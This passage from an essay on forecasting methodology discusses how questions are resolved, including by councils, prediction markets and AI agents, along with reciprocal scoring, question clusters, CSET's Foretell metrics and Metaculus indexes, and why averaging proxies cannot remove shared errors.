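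A resolution council is a standing panel that any forecasting project can use to settle questions. Under one plan, researchers with technical knowledge of AI would publicly pledge to vote about once a quarter on a batch of questions, for a symbolic payment. They could answer the Othello question, compare AI systems tested on different versions of a game, or decide whether a program relied on knowledge that people wrote into it.

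The plan didn't require members to explain their votes, which would make it hard for forecasters to learn how the council interprets a term. A council also doesn't help when its members know no more than the forecasters. A list of possible AI questions suggested using a council to estimate how much extinction risk would come from the first training run ten times the size of GPT-4's, but admitted that the council wouldn't necessarily have better information than anyone else.

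### Verdicts on real-money markets

Large prediction market platforms need far more verdicts than a few volunteers could provide. Polymarket resolves about a thousand markets a month and Kalshi nearly five thousand, according to Astral Codex Ten. At Kalshi, a staff member decides whether events meet the criteria.

Polymarket leaves the decision to holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA. They stake tokens on an answer, and the losing side forfeits tokens to the winners, so each voter wants to vote with the majority. The system works most of the time because the truth is usually the easiest answer to agree on, and because the tokens are worth more if people trust the verdicts.

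Polymarket's voting process failed on a question about whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States. Traders who had bet on "yes" pushed for a vote when Polymarket's staff were away and few other people were voting. Voters nearly always follow the staff's recommendation, but an employee recommended "no" with only two minutes left, too late for them to switch. Polymarket then changed its recommendation to match the vote, and "yes" won with 99%. Voters who are paid to agree with one another can settle on a wrong answer if they expect everyone else to choose it.

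Most disputes on these sites have a different cause. The judges have to apply detailed rules instead of answering the plain question, so adding a judge doesn't prevent technicalities that the rules create. After American forces bombed Venezuela and captured its president, Polymarket decided that this was not an invasion, because its rules required an attempt to take control of territory. Kalshi settled a market on the Oscars' television audience using the first figure in the *New York Times*, although the newspaper published a higher one the next day.

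### Questions that nobody resolves

Sometimes nobody judges a question when it should be resolved. A review of all 259 AI questions then on Metaculus included 41 that asked when something would happen. Forecasters had given five of these at least a 75% chance of resolving by the time of the review, but only two had. Comments on one of the other three suggested that it should have resolved too, which would have raised the count to three.

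The writer of many of the open questions told the reviewer that he planned to resolve up to 40 overdue ones within a few weeks, but he still hadn't done so eighteen months later.

Neglect like this can bias the record. If an AI reaches a milestone but nobody resolves the question about when that would happen, it looks as if no AI has reached it, and forecasters who expected rapid progress seem too optimistic. The review found weak evidence of such optimism, but for the date questions at least, some of that evidence may come from missing resolutions.

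### AI models as judges

AI models could clear such a backlog quickly. When Bosse and colleagues had an expert resolve 100 of their questions, each took 13 minutes on average, even with help from AI. At that rate, all 1,499 would have taken about 325 hours. Their AI agents resolved the whole set within eight days in January 2026.

The agents made four mistakes on the 100 questions the expert checked. One "yes" should have been "no", one "no" should have been "yes", and they answered two questions they should have annulled. Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

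High agreement among the agents doesn't show that their answers were accurate. The three copies of Gemini 3 Pro all agreed on about 91% of the questions, leaving 131 in dispute. An agent based on another model, Claude Opus 4.5, then judged the disputed questions. Where two of the three Gemini agents had agreed, it gave the same answer as they did 74% of the time. All five annulments came from Opus, and the Gemini agents alone would have annulled none. Bosse and colleagues found that Gemini tended to rely on the snippets in search results without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. Copies of one model share such tendencies, so agreement among three of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent judges.

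The error rate also comes from questions that had passed a filter for how easily an AI agent could resolve them, so it is poor evidence of how well a model would judge whether AI hype has faded. That question has no agreed answer to check the model against.

Ajeya Cotra's August 2026 review of her own forecasts shows some of the difficulties. She had two models, Fable and Sol, help grade ten predictions. One was that AI would be able to organize a child's birthday party for about 20 guests. Fable rated this as probably having happened without being documented, while Sol rated it as probably not having happened. Cotra leaned toward Sol's answer but recorded the result as unclear.

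Cotra had also predicted that AI would be able to make a coherent four-minute film from a one-paragraph prompt. Fable's initial verdict was that it could. When she asked the models for the best examples, they returned only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around (Planned Obsolescence). Asking an AI judge for its evidence as well as its verdict is therefore an easy and useful check.

Models might be more useful before a question opens. Astral Codex Ten supports the idea of having them write many pages of possible edge cases, which few people would have the patience to do, but predicts trouble the first time a model makes something up.

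### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

A judge cannot settle some questions, because the answer is decades away or concerns what would have happened under a different policy. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad et al., 2021) proposes a method that needs no verdict. It divides forecasters with strong records into two groups and rewards each person for coming close to the other group's median forecast. If a forecaster expects the other group to work carefully and reach the same conclusions as she does, her best estimate of their answer is also her best estimate of the truth.

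The first study randomly assigned people to different scoring methods on questions that later had answers. People scored on predicting other forecasters were as accurate as people scored on the outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group with neither incentive. In the second study, superforecasters used the method to estimate how 13 American government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that scoring methods of this kind are almost as good for evaluating forecasters as their actual results, and can be used before the outcomes are known.

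The danger is that everyone agrees on a lazy answer. Karger, Monrad and colleagues imagine three people who estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modeling. In each case, anyone who changes her answer alone loses the prize. For 500 million to be the only stable answer, everyone must know that at least one of them always does the serious modeling, and they must believe that careful work will lead everybody to the same number.

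That assumption is doubtful for the biggest questions about AI. In the conditional trees study, the average forecast of extinction from AI was 0.25% among superforecasters and 17% among experts. An expert who has to predict other experts' forecasts should answer about 17%, whatever she believes herself. If she has to predict superforecasters' forecasts, she should answer about 0.25%. She could score very well either way, but neither score would be evidence about the actual risk.

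Private information causes less trouble when other people can find it too. Suppose a forecaster has read an obscure article and thinks each of the 50 people in the other group has a 10% chance of finding it. The chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so she has good reason to use what she knows, as long as members of each group share what they find. This reasoning doesn't help someone whose advantage is a better argument that the others have heard and rejected.

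In their later paper on existential risk, Karger and colleagues recommend reciprocal scoring as a supplement to scoring against outcomes. For AI, the same people could answer short-term questions that will resolve and long-term questions that may never resolve. Their accuracy on the short-term questions would at least show whether they forecast AI well enough for their agreement on the long-term ones to be good evidence.

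## Combining several proxies

A forecaster who distrusts any single proxy, and doesn't want a judge to decide the answer, can combine several. This gives some protection against a loophole or a fluke in one of them. Whether it also gives a better answer about the target depends on how people choose the proxies and whether they tend to go wrong at the same time.

### Question clusters

Tetlock addresses the trade-off between rigor and relevance with question clusters, which are groups of short-term questions that each provide a little evidence about a larger one. His main example is whether China will become more aggressive. A single naval clash is weak evidence, so Tetlock would ask several questions, including whether China will try to block American naval forces in part of the western Pacific, clash with Japan around disputed islands, move against the Philippines at a contested reef, or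 raise its defense spending.

To connect the answers to the large question, he suggests estimating a likelihood ratio for each event, based on how probable it would be if each side of a debate were right. If the events are otherwise independent, the ratios multiply:

odds afterwards = odds before × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ.

Suppose the target has a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 0.25, and each of five events is 1.5 times as likely if the target is true as if it is false. If the events are otherwise independent and all five happen, the odds rise to 0.25 × 1.5⁵ = 1.9, a probability of about 65%. But if the five events always happen together, the last four add no information, and the probability rises only to 27%. Most real sets of proxies will fall somewhere between these extremes.

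The political scientist Margaret Levi objected that several actions together might not show a larger change, because China could have a separate reason for each one and never make a more aggressive decision about anything big. Tetlock agreed that a cluster of questions can't rule this out, but said it only needs to shift the debate toward one side. That seems right, provided the people debating have said beforehand how much each result would change their minds. Tetlock would like prominent commentators to write the questions themselves. In his most ambitious version, two rival camps write ten or twenty questions each, and a camp wins if it forecasts both sets better than its rival. He doubted that famous pundits would take part, because their fans already expect them to win.

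A cluster of proxies is also useless if its events don't lead to the outcome people care about. Karger and colleagues make this point about existential risk, where forecasts of short-term events help only if those events are precursors of a catastrophe.

Tetlock and J. Peter Scoblic later combined clusters with scenario planning, in which people imagine several futures in detail. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) reports their view that scenarios are too broad to be useful and forecasts too narrow. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, in one scenario life soon returned to normal, and in another the disruption lasted years. Forecasts of whether an effective vaccine would be available by the next spring could help a government decide which scenario to prepare for.

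### Foretell

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, tried a simplified version of this in 2020 on its forecasting site, Foretell. Page and colleagues began with three scenarios for 2025, which differed in the level of tension between the United States and China and the health of the American AI industry. They divided each scenario into predictors, the trends that would lead to it, and found one or more metrics for each. Foretell's forecasters, mostly graduate students, then predicted the metrics.

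Page and colleagues compared these forecasts with a projection of each metric's past values. They call the difference the trend departure:

(crowd's forecast − historical projection) / width of the projection's 95% confidence interval.

The crowd expected trade between the two countries to total $505 billion in 2021, $142 billion below the projection. Dividing that gap by the interval's width of $156 billion gives a departure of 0.9. Page and colleagues count it as positive because falling trade is a sign of rising tension. Dividing by the interval puts dollars, visas and opinion polls on one scale, and gives more weight to a departure from a steady trend than to one from an erratic trend.

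The result measures how far the metrics differ from what the crowd expected, rather than how high they are. A metric that rises steeply has a departure of 0 if the crowd expected it to rise at that pace.

Four metrics made up the predictor for US-China tensions:

| Metric | Trend departure | Equal weights | Alternative weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less US-China trade | 0.9 | 25% | 50% |
| Fewer O visas (for people of exceptional ability) to Chinese citizens | 1.1 | 25% | 20% |
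| More Americans with an unfavorable view of China | 0.5 | 25% | 20% |
| More Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace | 0 | 25% | 10% |
| Combined | | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Page and colleagues give the alternative weights as an example for someone who thinks trade is especially important and the incursions are not. With these weights, the sum is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.77. A military analyst might prefer nearly the reverse, with 50% on the incursions, 10% on visas and 20% on each of the others. The same forecasts would then give about 0.4, or about half as much.

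Page and colleagues could have combined the predictors in the same way into one number for each scenario. They didn't because they had too few metrics and predictors. A second round of averaging would have magnified the errors from choosing and weighting them without adding any insight to make up for it.

Their own figures suggest how badly it could have gone. In the scenario they called "Virtually Integrated", tensions ease and AI companies thrive with a remote, global workforce. Three of its five predictors pointed the wrong way, and Page and colleagues judged the other two scenarios more likely. But the predictor for remote work had a departure of 5.2, presumably because of the pandemic, and it rested on a single metric, the number of remote jobs for software engineers. With the signs set to fit the scenario, the average of the five is

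(−0.6 − 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.3 + 5.2) / 5 = 0.86,

the highest of the three scenarios. One figure about job postings would have reversed the conclusion.

### How the crowd did

CSET later checked the first 16 metrics to resolve. For trade in 2020, the projection was $635 billion, the crowd's average forecast was $510 billion and the actual figure was $560 billion. The crowd missed by 0.3 times the width of the confidence interval and the projection by 0.5 times. Over all 16 metrics, the average error was 0.34 widths for the crowd and about 0.55 for the projection. The crowd was clearly closer on eight metrics and the projection on three, with five ties. CSET warns that the sample was small and that some forecasters may have seen data from the period they were predicting.

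Four of the crowd's biggest misses came in two related pairs. The crowd expected funding for facial recognition companies and media controversy about the technology to stay on trend, but both fell sharply. It also expected the US Department of Defense's AI contracts and AI grants to be well above trend, but both were below it. Page and colleagues had averaged contracts and grants to predict defense spending on AI. Averaging couldn't cancel the errors, because both were in the same direction.

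The test shows only that the crowd could forecast the metrics. It is no evidence that falling trade and fewer visas mean greater tension.

Foretell's next project dealt with that link more directly. Page (2021), in *Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement*, studied the relationship between the Department of Defense and Silicon Valley. He interviewed 17 people from defense, industry and academia. Ten expected the relationship to improve over five years, and seven did not. He used the interviews to identify six factors that might affect the relationship and two measures of its state, then chose 19 metrics to represent them. The interviewees and nearly 400 Foretell users forecast the metrics.

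The two groups of interviewees differed significantly on three metrics. The optimists expected big technology companies to have higher revenue and larger defense contracts, and they expected fewer Americans to have low confidence in the military. The gap on contracts was half a billion dollars for 2024, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Campaigns combine stakeholder and crowd judgment to inform complex policy issues*. The crowd agreed with the other group on all three metrics (CSET). The finding is suggestive but not strong, because with 19 metrics to compare, about one would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance.

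The interviewees mostly agreed about what each factor would do. For instance, 82% thought more Chinese military aggression would improve the relationship, so incursions into Japanese airspace were a good sign for it, even though they were a bad sign for US-China relations. But they disagreed about the American technology sector. Nearly half of the optimists thought a stronger sector would help, and nobody in the other group did. The crowd's lower forecast for revenue should therefore make some of the optimists less hopeful, but it gives the other group no reason to change its view. An index would have to give revenue one weight and one sign, which would hide this disagreement.

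### Metaculus's indexes

Metaculus does publish a single number. Its indexes turn forecasts on a set of questions into a value between −100 and 100. Metaculus explains that the author of an index, who may be one person or a group, picks the questions, weights each by how informative it is, and decides whether a "yes" should raise or lower the total. The index is the weighted average. A formula that fits this description is

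100 × Σ wᵢdᵢ(2pᵢ − 1) / Σ wᵢ,

where wᵢ is a question's weight, pᵢ is the probability of "yes", and dᵢ is 1 if a "yes" raises the index and −1 if it lowers it.

An invented index of how ready the world is for AGI might combine three forecasts. A law on audits has weight 3 and a 60% chance, a treaty has weight 2 and a 30% chance, and a serious accident, which lowers the index, has weight 1 and an 80% chance. The index is 100 × (3 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.6)/6 = −13, which is not a probability. A value of 0 is even harder to interpret, because it could come from forecasts of 50% on every question or from a mixture of near-certain good news and near-certain bad news.

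The real AGI readiness index began in November 2024 with a workshop at The Curve, a conference about AI. The organizers told participants to assume that AGI arrives in 2030, and asked what three questions they would ask an oracle about the world just before then. The group debated the suggestions and cut them to eight. Each participant then distributed ten points among the questions. Two tied for first place, one about legislation requiring developers to follow their own published safety policies, accept outside audits and be transparent, and the other about a public list of AI safety incidents.

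The oracle helps find informative questions, but nobody would waste its answer on something that seems certain. The group therefore had reason to drop even a vital condition if everyone expected it to be met. If that expectation later proved wrong, the index wouldn't change.

The prompt also assumes that AGI arrives in 2030, but Metaculus' *AGI Readiness Index* announced another question, about a treaty to share the benefits of AI, without that condition. If AGI were imminent, people might be much more alarmed, and governments might pass more laws, than forecasters expect on average across possible futures.

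Metaculus says that the conditional trees study by McCaslin and colleagues partly inspired the indexes. An author could base the weights on value of information, the measure used in that study, but Metaculus also allows weights that are "completely 'vibes-based'" and hopes readers will dispute them. The aim is to produce an index quickly, without a long series of conditional forecasts and without necessarily defining the ultimate question. This saves a great deal of work, but no one can show that the weights are wrong unless readiness has been defined.

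In July 2026, Metaculus listed two indexes about AI. The readiness index still had eight questions, and the AI Diffusion Index had 21 on how quickly society adopts AI through 2030. Metaculus had also planned indexes on AI for the public good and on China's AI capabilities, but neither was on the list.

Metaculus users had forecast an index long before this. Anthony (2018), in *What will be the value of the (herein described) "AI winter index"*, asked for its value at the end of 2021. The 79 forecasters predicted −0.632, and the result was −0.5. From those two numbers, a reader can calculate the miss of 0.132 but can't tell whether it is large or small, or whether AI was closer to a winter than people had expected. If someone predicts a 63% fall in investment and it falls by 50%, the error is easy to understand, but to interpret an error in an index, a reader also needs to know its components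 and scale.

### What averaging can't remove

It is tempting to think that an average of many proxies must be less biased than any one of them. This is true only of errors that differ from proxy to proxy. Suppose each proxy's error has two parts: one of its own, typically 8 points, and one that it shares with all the others, typically 6 points. The typical error of an average of n proxies is then

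√(6² + 8²/n).

The typical error in the average of the proxies is 10 points for one proxy, 7.2 for four and 6.3 for sixteen. It never falls below 6, however many proxies the author adds.

Proxies for AI progress share many errors. An index of ten AI-related search terms would fall if people took their questions to chatbots instead, even if their interest in AI hadn't changed. Mistakes in the answer keys of ten benchmarks may largely cancel out, but if all ten consist of tidy tasks with quick feedback, they will all exaggerate how useful the models are in ordinary work. Replacing some benchmarks with revenue figures would probably help more than adding another ten benchmarks, because revenue figures are subject to different errors.

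Averaging also can't correct for a one-sided choice of questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* discusses this problem in the index on American democracy, whose questions come from Bright Line Watch. One question about bribery mentions payments into a cryptocurrency, a form of corruption so far associated with Republicans. Outsiders can't tell whether the group looked equally hard for forms more typical of Democrats. More questions from the same group would probably have the same slant.

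For AI readiness, people can disagree even about whether a proxy should raise or lower the index. Somebody who thinks regulation gets in the way of useful safety work might want a new law to lower it. By the formula above, a law with 20% of the weight and a 90% chance of passing adds 16 points with a positive sign and subtracts 16 with a negative one. Two people who agree on every forecast but disagree on that sign would therefore get indexes 32 points apart.

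Calculating an index for past years adds another bias. In 2025, the writers of the democracy questions may have left out things that had already happened because including them seemed dull, which would make earlier years look healthier than they were. Astral Codex Ten has more confidence in how the index moves after its launch, because later events can't change the slant of a fixed set of questions. For example, the index's expected value for 2027–2028 fell from 47% in late 2025 to 39%, and that drop is informative even to someone who thinks both figures are too high.

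This argument holds only if an index's questions stay the same. Astral Codex Ten counted 153 questions in the democracy index, while Metaculus listed 40 in July 2026. They may just have counted differently, but if Metaculus removed most of the questions, the index's values before and after the change would not be comparable.

A large index also needs enough forecasters for every question. Metaculus uses a median, which a few extreme answers can't easily shift if many people take part. But Metaculus' *What percentage of business leaders will describe their deployment of AI* (2025), a question from the AI Diffusion community that may not be in the index, had only three forecasters in October 2025, so its median was just the middle forecaster's answer.

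### An index, a list or a pair

The simplest alternative to an index is to publish a few proxies side by side. Suppose that in one year searches about AI fall by 30%, news articles about it fall by 10% and investment rises by 40%. An index that averaged these changes would show no change, while the separate figures show that public attention declined and investors became keener. Whether this counts as fading hype depends on whether the forecaster meant hype among the public or among investors.

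AI Futures' *AI Winter Is Coming?*, written before ChatGPT, describes a similar disagreement between proxies. Investment in AI was at record levels, but searches for AI terms in rich countries seemed to have been flat for two years. The article treated the flat searches as a hint that a downturn might be near. No AI winter followed, so investment was the better guide in this case. Averaging the two proxies would have hidden the need to choose between them.

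A list also makes it harder for errors to cancel unnoticed. Suppose an index gives two questions equal weight, and a "yes" to either raises it. A forecaster gives the first a 90% chance of "yes" and the second 10%, but the first resolves "no" and the second "yes". The index matches her expectation, even though her Brier score is 0.81 on each question.

A forecaster who lists several proxies can later point to whichever one suits her. She can prevent this by publishing a rule in advance, for example, that hype has faded if at least two of the three measures fall by 20%. Under that rule, a single extreme figure, like the one for remote jobs at Foretell, can't decide the result. An index is more useful for following many questions over the years and noticing when the general outlook changes, as long as the separate forecasts remain visible.

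A forecaster can test whether proxies reflect the target by pairing them with a direct question, which neither an index nor a list does. Tetlock credits the idea to Drazen Prelec of MIT. In the example, people would forecast indicators of Russian aggression and also predict whether a panel of experts would consider Russia more aggressive at the end of 2016 than in 2015. The panel's verdict is a judged resolution and is subject to judges' errors, but people can compare the indicators with it.

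For AI hype, the pair might be a count of news articles and a panel's verdict on whether hype had faded. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that the count falls, a 40% chance that the panel says yes, and a 35% chance of both. Her forecasts then imply a 70% chance of a yes if the count falls (0.35/0.50) and a 10% chance if it doesn't (0.05/0.50). If the count falls and the panel says no, readers can see that the proxy didn't match the target. One such case is weak evidence against her 70%, but repeating the pair every year would gradually show how far to trust the count.

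Metaculus could do the same with its readiness index by asking a panel in January 2030 how well prepared the world is. If the index stood at +60 but the panel found the world badly unprepared, that would be a good reason to change the index's weights, though a favorable verdict wouldn't prove them right.
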